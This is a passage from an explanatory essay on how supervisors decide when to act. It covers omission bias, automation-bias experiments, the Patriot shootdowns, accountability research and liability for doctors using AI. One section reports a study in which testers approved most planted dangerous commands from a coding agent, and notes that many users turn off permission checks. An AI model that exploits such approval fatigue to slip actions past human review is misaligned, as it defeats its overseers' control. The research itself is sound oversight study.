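That experiment also showed how people can wait for evidence they cannot get. The researchers told the students that 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to dying from the vaccine, but that no test could identify them. The students were still answering in terms of the overall death rate among vaccinated children, so the susceptible group should not have affected their answers. Yet the average rate they would accept for their own child fell to 4.4 in 10,000, and to 3.2 when the researchers attributed the susceptibility to a particular chemical in the body. Telling students about a group susceptible to the disease itself made no such difference. Similarly, a supervisor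 who thinks about a missing reading may delay declaring even when no one can obtain it.

Later work supports the effect but suggests that it is weaker for decisions. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found a moderate average effect (0.45 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they chose what to do, and there were some signs of publication bias. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman used 313 participants to replicate an earlier experiment on moral judgement. However, Connolly and Reb argue in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* that the vaccination studies have not convincingly demonstrated such a bias.

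Doctors have recognised this bias in their own work. Awanzo and Thompson describe a case report in which a 15-year-old's doctors concluded afterwards that they had feared a bleed from blood-thinning treatment more than a clot that might spread to his lungs without it. But supervisors may be less prone to the bias than this suggests, because intervening is part of their job. Ritov and Baron cite earlier research in which people in positions of responsibility showed the opposite bias, preferring to act.

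### How often people stay silent, and when they should

Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high close to the ground. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) estimated that about 3.5% of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3% of those. In a survey for the Foundation, pilots who had continued an unstable approach recalled perceiving less risk than those who had abandoned one. This suggests that many of them noticed the signs but did not judge them sufficient.

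This does not mean that 34 of those 35 crews made an error. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, and abandoning a landing has its own dangers. According to the Foundation's report, about one in ten reports of abandoned landings describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. A pilot who is slightly too fast over a long, dry runway may be right to land, even though this breaks the rule. The rule should not necessarily allow it, though, because pilots who make exceptions for themselves will sometimes misjudge them.

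Hospitals have a similar problem with emergency teams, which ward staff should call when a patient's pulse, breathing or other signs cross set limits. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman et al., 2005) reports a trial of such teams in 23 Australian hospitals. In the hospitals with a team, staff called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. The figure does not show which of the four failures was responsible. A nurse may not have measured the patient's breathing, may have thought the reading was normal for that patient, or may have wanted to call but feared criticism.

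The figure also leaves out everyone who met the criteria and recovered without the team, because it covers only patients who ended up in intensive care. If many patients recovered this way, a nurse who waited could often have been right. The trial found no significant reduction in a combined measure of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. The teams may have helped little, or staff may have called them too rarely for a benefit to appear.

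False declarations can do serious harm. An emergency team that attends one patient leaves others, and a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind. Large evacuations can kill people. Alison and colleagues cite the Japanese inquiry that criticised delays in the response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, but dozens of hospital and nursing home patients also died during or soon after the evacuation. The Fukushima emergency was real, but a needless evacuation would expose similar patients to the same danger without any benefit.

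Declarations also lose their value if people make them too readily. An aircraft that declares an emergency goes ahead of the queue, which helps only if most of the others are willing to wait. If every crew with less fuel than it wanted had declared an emergency on the night of the Avianca crash, the controllers could not have told which aircraft had too little for a second approach.

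## How displays, recommendations and approval prompts close a question

What supervisors see on the screen, and when they see it, affects how soon they stop checking. A machine's suggestion gives them an answer they can accept without looking further. A request for approval is supposed to make them check, but after dozens of requests they may approve without reading.

### A suggestion that comes first

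Airline pilots often have to change their route in flight because of the weather. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave this task to 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots used a program that displayed weather maps and calculated fuel and arrival times.

The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the "sketching" version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on one navigation point after another. In the "on request" version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The "automatic" version had both features and also displayed a suggested route at the start, before the pilot had examined the weather.

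All the pilots worked through the same four flights. On the third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown and merged. A western route was better. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten.

| Version | Flight 1: chose the computer's (reasonable) route | Flight 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | Flight 3: chose the poor eastern route |
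|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| On request | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic | 9 | 9 | 4 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an account of the same experiment for NASA, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The difference was four pilots instead of one. Neither account gives a significance test for this comparison. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.30, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

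The first flight provides firmer evidence that the version mattered. All 30 pilots went north of a storm, but most of those who sketched their own route kept further from it than the computer proposed. The difference in chosen routes was significant (p < 0.004). Layton and colleagues had asked the pilots to think aloud, which helped to show why. A pilot who drew the route one leg at a time had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north a little longer. The pilot zoomed in on the map, saw that the earlier turn passed close to the forecast storm, and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Nearly all the pilots with the other two versions looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed to clear the storm comfortably.

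So by suggesting a route, the computer also removed the step at which the pilots who sketched their own had found a reason for doubt. Both routes were reasonable on this flight, however, and accepting the computer's was not an error.

On the third flight, nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either other group. Several of them planned the western route, saw that it met moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then took the eastern route by default and showed no sign of asking how far the storms beside it might move. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

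These pilots were still looking for alternatives, but they had stopped examining the suggestion itself. Asking them to consider another route would have achieved little, because they already had one. They needed to test the eastern route as strictly as they had tested the western one.

### Before or after the pilot's own judgement

The experiment does not establish that a computer should withhold its suggestion until the pilot has formed a view, because the pilots who sketched never received a suggestion. Pilots with the "on request" version could study the weather before asking for one, and three still chose the poor route, compared with four in the automatic group. With only ten pilots per group, that difference could easily be chance. A direct test would give everyone the same poor suggestion, half before they had recorded their own choice and half afterwards.

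*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) combines the results for the 30 pilots with those for 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. It concludes that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can change how they assess the situation as well as which plan they choose. This makes an effect of timing more plausible, but the dispatchers used the same three designs, so the difficulty remains.

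Withholding suggestions also has drawbacks. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south around a storm, into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north. On the third flight, one of the pilots who sketched went so far around the storms that the flight used 24% more fuel than it would have on the western route, and two others made six attempts each before settling on a route. With a storm approaching, such a long search could lead to a late decision.

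### Reporting a condition or commanding an action

Designers can also choose how much of the answer to display. A status display shows what is wrong, and a command display shows what to do about it. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two for ice on an aircraft. Ice can form on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. A pilot who mistakes one for the other may make things worse, because the recovery from a tailplane stall is in some ways the opposite of that from a wing stall.

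Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which they encountered icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the kind of icing, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. Both displays helped when the information was accurate, but pilots with either display did worse than pilots with none when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did the most harm with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

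*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes most of this harm to pilots following the aid although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The pilots therefore received the contrary evidence without having to look for it. A command may make such evidence easier to miss because the pilot can obey it without working out what is wrong, and so has less reason to notice that the aircraft's behavior doesn't match the diagnosis.

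Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This follows if the two displays are equally helpful when the advice is accurate, because the command display then has no benefit to offset the greater harm it does when the advice is wrong. If commands are more helpful when accurate, the choice depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose that, compared with a status display, a command display leads pilots to handle two more encounters in every hundred correctly when the advice is accurate, and 20 fewer when it is wrong. The command display is then better overall if the advice is wrong less than one time in 11. Commands may also save time, which could outweigh a few extra errors when the pilot has only seconds to respond.

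Later evidence is mixed. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment on military command decisions by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, in which wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended a single best option. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and had to identify faults in it. One aid gave a diagnosis, a second added a list of actions, and a third would also carry out the actions if the student agreed. Manzey and colleagues expected the more automated aids to produce more uncritical reliance, but they found a similar degree of it with all three.

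This may be because all three aids supplied a diagnosis. A student who accepted a wrong diagnosis would probably have chosen the wrong repair without being told to. Sarter and Schroeder's status display also gave pilots a conclusion by naming the kind of icing. Neither experiment shows what would happen with a display that only made the raw evidence easier to read.

### Aids that watch for problems

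People who rely on a monitoring aid may miss problems that it does not flag. To measure this effect, the psychologist Skitka worked with Kathleen Mosier to compare people who had such an aid with people who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the work.

Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

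The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. They may have relied on it because checking took attention away from the joystick task, in which case some of their reliance was sensible. Overall, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the students without it.

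Going by the report's averages, students who had the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than the others on the 88 events it handled properly and, by subtraction, about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. These estimates are rough, partly because any response to one of the six unannounced events counted as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button. But they suggest that the aid would have stopped being useful if it had failed on more than about one event in five, assuming the students relied on it just as much.

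The average also treats every event as equally important. If a mistake on one of the 12 failures had been twice as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. Mistakes on failures could easily be that much more harmful in a real plant, because designers are most likely to overlook unusual faults and operators are least prepared for them.

In a second experiment with the same simulation, half the participants saw the reminder "Verify" on the display with every instruction from the aid. They made about as many errors of both kinds as those who did not. The reminder appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, so it did not indicate which ones to check.

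### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

Students who followed a wrong instruction might not have looked at the gauges, or they might have looked but trusted the aid more. Putting the evidence in front of people should help if they aren't looking at it, but may make no difference if they look and discount what they see.

Skitka tried to find out by giving new groups of students written scenarios that stated all the evidence. In one scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang while flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario that gave different figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges.

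The students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no overall preference for the computer. Separate scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave the same result. Skitka took this as a sign that the students in the flight simulation had mostly failed to look at the gauges. If people undervalued gauges compared with computers, they should have done so on paper too.

The inference is reasonable but indirect. The students with the written scenarios had no joystick to attend to, and they read exact reliability figures that a supervisor seldom has. Someone under pressure could still glance at a gauge and dismiss its reading. The average also hid differences between people. In the aircraft scenario, many students leaned somewhat towards the computer and many others about as far towards the gauges.

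More direct evidence comes from the life-support simulation, which hides each reading until the participant clicks on it, so researchers can tell who has checked. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with it in which 21% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not checked all the readings they needed to, and only a minority of those who had checked all of them made the error. This agrees with Skitka's conclusion. But a later experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that people can also make the error by discounting what they see, or by opening a contradictory reading without taking it in.

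Skitka's scenarios also suggested that people may follow a wrong instruction because they would rather do something than nothing, which Skitka calls an action bias. In the flight simulation, the aid always told users to act, while the gauges usually indicated that no action was needed. In the reactor scenario, students tended to favour whichever source indicated a shutdown, even if it was less reliable, and this tendency was stronger when a failure could release radioactivity.

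It could equally be good judgement. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If the two are independent and overheating was 50% likely beforehand, the probability of overheating is about 31%. Shutting down is then the better choice if leaving an overheating reactor running is more than 2.25 times as bad as shutting down a healthy one. That seems a modest requirement when radioactivity could escape. Overheating is rare in real reactors, so the students may have been too quick to assume it was likely, but the scenario did not say how rare it was.

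### A missing reply and a veto window

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, according to FlightGlobal (2004), another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

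Writers on automation often use these deaths to illustrate management by exception. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) says the operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Her source is a 2003 Army report, but she dates the war to 2004 and describes the two incidents together.

The official British account of the Tornado's loss, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), says instead that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage and launched the missile themselves. This is closer to management by consent. Patriot did have a more automatic mode. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report, says that Patriots in both Gulf wars engaged ballistic missiles automatically while operators monitored them.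 The ten-second figure may describe that mode, but it does not describe the Tornado's loss well.

The length of a veto window limits which checks an operator can make. If it takes 30 seconds to reach another unit by radio, an operator with ten seconds cannot use that unit's information. The operator can only veto on a general suspicion of the machine or let the window close. If it closes, the machine proceeds as if the operator had judged the target hostile, even if the operator has made no judgement.

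A veto window might also make people more watchful. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others in which participants spent more time checking an aid's diagnoses when it would act unless they vetoed it than when it only recommended actions. Manzey and colleagues caution that the conditions also differed in time pressure and that practice had a strong effect.

The Patriot crew had a minute to check, but few means of doing so. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. They also lacked the codes for one of the two systems that could have identified the Tornado as friendly. They queried the aircraft with the other system and received no reply. The computer treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile, since a missile would not reply either.

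The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a fault in its power supply. It also found that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. The Tornado crew had checked that the switches were set correctly, and they had no reason to use the procedure for aircraft with failed equipment. A missing signal misled both crews. The Patriot crew received no reply from the aircraft and took it for an enemy missile, while the Tornado crew received no warning and assumed their equipment was working.

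The inquiry also found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the aircraft's flight path would probably have changed enough that it no longer looked like a missile. In that sense waiting was a worthwhile check, and firing was premature. But the crew did not know this, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found they had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. Trainers and designers had settled much of the question before the Tornado appeared on the screen. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence also blamed the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide when they could have been limited to the known threat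 from Iraq.

### The fiftieth approval prompt

Management by consent protects against a machine's mistakes only if the person reads each request before approving it. Approval fatigue is the tendency to examine requests less carefully as they accumulate.

In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people respond to its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approved 97% of its requests for permission to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for the work.

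Neither figure measures how carefully people read. If 97% of the commands were harmless and useful, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97%. Users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so a rejection is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step. Plans may also need correcting more often than commands do. Still, users can easily compare a plan with what they had in mind, while a single command may mean little to someone who is not following the details.

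A better test is to insert a request that people clearly ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request appeared early in a session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more others.

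If real users behave like these testers, an approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe. The testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands and about 97% of commands overall. At those rates, if 10 in every 10,000 commands were dangerous, about 9 in every 10,000 approved commands would be dangerous too. An organisation that counts each approval as a human safety check would greatly overestimate its protection.

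However, real users may not behave like the testers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no projects of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. They might therefore have read less carefully than they would on their own computers. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them read more carefully. The study does not show which effect was larger.

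The fall from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people at different points instead of tracking each person over time. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more requests, which would make them overrepresented among those who had already handled 50 or more. Fatigue remains a plausible explanation, but to show it, the researchers would need to randomize when each tester saw the dangerous command, or give each tester several. Anthropic's article does not say that the timing was random.

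Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support replacing most approval requests with its own automated reviewer, and compared the testers with that product. The company chose the commands and the setting, and different choices could have made people look better or worse, though this does not make the count of 143 wrong.

Approving a request without reading it is not always premature closure. Suppose that reading a request takes ten seconds and always reveals whether the command is dangerous, and that one command in 10,000 is. On average, reading is then worth the time only if a dangerous command would do damage equal to more than about 28 hours of work. The damage might be less than that for someone experimenting with backed-up files, but it would plainly be more for someone whose agent can delete a company's customer records.

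Many users have turned off at least some approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Adding more requests to prevent hasty approvals may therefore result in people reviewing fewer decisions.

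Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Requests to approve these changes would be rarer than the requests in its study, and the person would have more to lose by approving a bad one. Both differences could make people read more carefully, but the study didn't test either of them.

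## How responsibility and blame change the moment of decision

People may read an approval request more carefully if they expect to answer for the result, but "being responsible" can mean several things. Authority is the right to decide. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision. Liability is exposure to a penalty, such as damages or dismissal, if things go wrong. The chemical plant operator might have the authority to cut the feed but not to evacuate the building, might have to explain to the shift manager why they did or didn't cut the feed, and might lose their job if the reactor is wrecked.

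Authority should not change how sure anyone needs to be before acting, but it can change when the operator should speak up. If only the manager can order an evacuation and takes ten minutes to reach, the operator should call while the evidence is still fairly weak. Accountability should lead people to make checks they would otherwise skip. This would delay closure, which is an improvement only if the checks are worth making.

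Liability changes the consequences of a mistake for the person deciding. Based on the harms, the operator's threshold for responding was 0.1. If the company disciplines misses and false alarms equally, an operator who thinks only of the discipline will use a threshold of 0.5 and stay silent about a one-in-five chance of a blockage. If it punishes only misses, such an operator will call the emergency crew for almost anything. The operator will respond at the right time only if the penalties are in the same proportion as the harms.

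In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss intelligence analysts who have to judge whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. They argue that unless accountability improves the analysts' information or how they use it, it can only exchange one kind of mistake for another. Evidence that accountable people declare more often, or less often, therefore doesn't show that they decide better.

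### Why having to justify a decision might delay closure

The psychologist Philip Tetlock argues that accountability can improve thinking. He assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer not to think harder than necessary. The easiest course is therefore to agree with their audience, but if they don't know what it believes, they have to prepare for objections from any side, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. This means considering evidence against their first idea, so it should delay closure. The argument applies only to people who have not yet taken a position. Someone who has may look weak if they change it, and will put their effort into defending it.

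*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested this on 325 people. Participants gave their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment, and wrote down their thoughts on each issue either before or after doing so. Some expected to justify their opinions to another participant, and the researchers promised the rest anonymity. Coders scored the complexity of the thoughts from 1 (a single point of view) to 7.

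| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written before the opinion | Complexity, thoughts written after the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected an audience whose views they did not know wrote the most complex thoughts if they had not yet stated an opinion. If they had already stated one, their thoughts were simpler than those of anonymous participants, who had nobody to answer to. Stating an opinion made no significant difference to the anonymous participants.

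Tetlock and colleagues expected people to shift almost automatically towards the views of a known audience, but people shifted only if they had written down their thoughts first. Agreeing with an audience may therefore take more thought than the argument assumes.

More complex thoughts are not necessarily more accurate, and a political opinion has no gauge to check it against. The accountable participants also all knew before stating an opinion that they would have to justify it, so the experiment shows the effect of committing oneself early but not the effect of learning about accountability late. *Accountability*, Psych Safety's summary of Tetlock's work, describes an earlier study using a murder trial, in which accountability helped only people who knew about it before they saw the evidence.

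Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in their review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, that accountability helps when people know beforehand that they must justify their process to an audience whose view they do not know. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* adds that accountability helps only if the bias comes from neglecting relevant cues. Premature closure often comes from such neglect. A shift manager who wants the plant operator to think again should therefore ask for reasons before the operator writes "sensor fault" in the log, without hinting at the answer.

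### How accountability can harden a position or delay it

The same effort to anticipate objections can lead people to give weight to things that don't matter. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to predict things such as another student's grades from the number of hours he studied. Some also received irrelevant facts, such as that he played tennis three or four times a month. The irrelevant facts made predictions more moderate, especially among students who expected to justify their predictions. These accountable students also responded more to relevant extra facts. They used more of the information but were no better at judging which parts were useful.

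An operator who expects an inquiry might check three pumps unrelated to the cooling line. Each check takes time, and each normal reading may wrongly make a blockage in the line seem less likely. Accountability could therefore prevent premature closure but cause a late declaration.

People may also delay because acting could hurt someone. In a later paper, *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) found that accountability strengthens people's preference for leaving things as they are when a change would harm someone. Accountability could therefore add to the omission bias of a supervisor whose evacuation order might injure somebody.

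Accountability for results can make people cling to a decision. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which accountability for the process reduced this persistence and led people to search for information more thoroughly. One explanation is that having to answer for results adds stress without showing people how to do better.

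Patil and colleagues doubt that these experiments apply directly to organisations. Participants usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators approved of, so they had to choose one that could withstand criticism from anyone. Pilots and power station operators work under written procedures. If they know that an inquiry will judge them only on whether they completed the checklist, they can satisfy it by doing so, even when the checklist does not fit the fault.

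Experienced staff can also tailor what they say to an audience they know well. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting of advertising professionals in which accountability sometimes led participants to emphasise information acceptable to their own group over the most accurate information. If a supervisor's manager dislikes shutdowns, having to explain one may be a reason to wait.

### Accountability and automated aids

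In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a flight simulation to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. Cummings writes that participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. *Check the box!* (2023), a paper on the use of AI in hiring, identifies the effective forms as accountability for overall performance and for the accuracy of decisions.

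The finding is encouraging because both kinds of error fell. If accountability had only made participants more reluctant to act, they would probably have followed fewer wrong instructions but missed more events. It also complicates the preference for judging people by their process, since these participants answered for performance and accuracy, which are at least partly results. Answering for results may do less harm when it is obvious how to improve them, as in this kind of simulation, where participants can look at the instruments.

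In a parallel study of professional pilots in a simulated modern cockpit, however, telling them they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

This association does not show that feeling accountable made the pilots more careful, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. The researchers also looked for the association only after the experiment. The instruction may have failed because airline pilots already expect to answer for their flying. If so, the instruction would be less useful in the workplaces where it seems most appropriate.

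*Check the box!* also reports an experiment. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. The researchers told one group that the law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. These instructions come close to the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock recommend.

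The instructions made people feel more responsible (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 in the control group), but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. Another group, which learned that similar systems had made errors, checked more on some measures. In the first task, this group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages about applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group. They did not choose better applicants either, perhaps because the task was easy, as every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

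The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of responsibility. The responsible group opened 10.5 of the detailed pages in the first task, about two more than the control group, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from four fewer to eight more. Responsibility could therefore have had no effect or nearly doubled the number of pages opened.

Skitka found a similar pattern in the second experiment of the NASA report. Students trained about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Those told only that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. People seem to benefit more from knowing how a machine can fail than from being told that it is their duty to check it. However, the training about errors did not help students notice events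 that the aid failed to announce.

### Feeling too little responsibility, or taking too much blame

Cummings argues that a computer can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. Her main medical example is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to help judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend it only for consultation. But if its predictions are usually right, busy doctors may come to treat its recommendation as the default and feel that the computer decided to withdraw life support.

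APACHE predicts well for groups of patients, so a doctor still has to ask whether the patient in front of them is an exception. A doctor who feels that the decision belongs to the computer has less reason to ask, and this would encourage premature closure.

Some of Cummings's evidence concerns physical distance more than reliance on a computer's judgement, such as Stanley Milgram's finding that people were more willing to give someone electric shocks when they could not see the victim. Skitka's first NASA experiment is more relevant. Students who felt that the automated aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and commission errors (r = 0.66). But they reported this feeling in a questionnaire after the flights, so some may just have been describing how much they had relied on the aid.

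People may welcome such a buffer when a decision is unpleasant. In experiments by Mary Steffel and colleagues, summarised in Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it affected someone else as when it affected only themselves. A supervisor who passes a decision up to a manager may delay it, while one who leaves it to the machine may close it too soon. But the buffer could also help an emergency commander who keeps deliberating because every option will hurt somebody, since a computer's recommendation might make the choice easier to bear and the decision quicker.

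The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. The Patriot crew, who had few means of checking, would have been in this position if their superiors had blamed them.

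Blame cannot make operators check better if they have no way to check. When the veto window is too short for any check, an operator who expects blame for harmful actions will veto more actions, including good ones, and one who expects blame for interfering will let more proceed. In a single incident, an operator can also feel that the machine is in charge until it fails and then be blamed for the failure.

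### What jurors blame

A doctor's decision to accept or reject an AI system's advice may affect their legal liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice to provide either standard or unusual care. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were less exposed to liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection.

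A doctor therefore seems legally safest when the AI and customary practice agree. That agreement is usually also good evidence that both are right, but the AI may have learned from customary practice and share its mistakes. The doctor would then have little legal reason to look further when both are wrong.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, consider how doctors would respond to different liability rules. If following AI advice shields doctors from liability, they will be more likely to rely on it even when it seems wrong. If they are liable for any departure from standard practice, they are likely to reject surprising advice even when it is right. Both rules encourage doctors to stop weighing the case, either by accepting the AI's answer under the first rule or by defaulting to standard practice under the second.

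Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that, for now, doctors are safest using AI to confirm their own judgement. That may be sound legal advice, but it is a poor rule for deciding when to stop looking if a doctor stops whenever the AI agrees and discounts it whenever it disagrees.

A study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 examined how doctors use AI as well as whether they follow it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that the researchers gave mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the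 radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion.

The jurors may have been reasonable to take a second review as a sign of care. But radiologists may respond by reviewing every scan twice, even when the second look isn't worth the delay. In a suspected stroke, delay can also cause permanent harm. The jurors saw only a patient harmed by a missed bleed, not one whose treatment came too late because of a second review. An employer could judge more fairly than a jury because it can also review decisions that ended well and cases in which extra checks delayed treatment.

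### Sharing responsibility in a crew

In the second NASA experiment, Skitka tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed, using 48 students who worked alone and 48 two-person crews. In each crew, the "pilot" handled the controls and both members monitored the instruments. The "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

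Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Crews did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. If two people each miss about three events in ten, and their lapses are independent, they should both miss only about one event in ten. With this many participants, an improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up in the results.

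The lapses were probably not independent, because both crew members could rely on the same aid. They may also have relied on each other, which psychologists call social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. The co-pilots may instead have been too busy with arithmetic, or may have noticed a problem and not mentioned it. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and a trained crew with a settled division of work might do better.

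Cummings suggests designing systems that need as few people as possible to make a decision, so that responsibility is less diffuse. Skitka's results don't directly support this, since people working alone did no better than crews. A single supervisor may still share responsibility with the machine. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that people may feel less answerable if they can say "the model suggested it" or if no policy specifies who checks its output.

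A crew can also declare an emergency late because each member thinks another has dealt with it. Naming one person to make the declaration is not always enough. The Avianca captain had named someone, but he also needed to hear the word "emergency" said over the radio.

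## How the possibility of undoing a decision changes its timing

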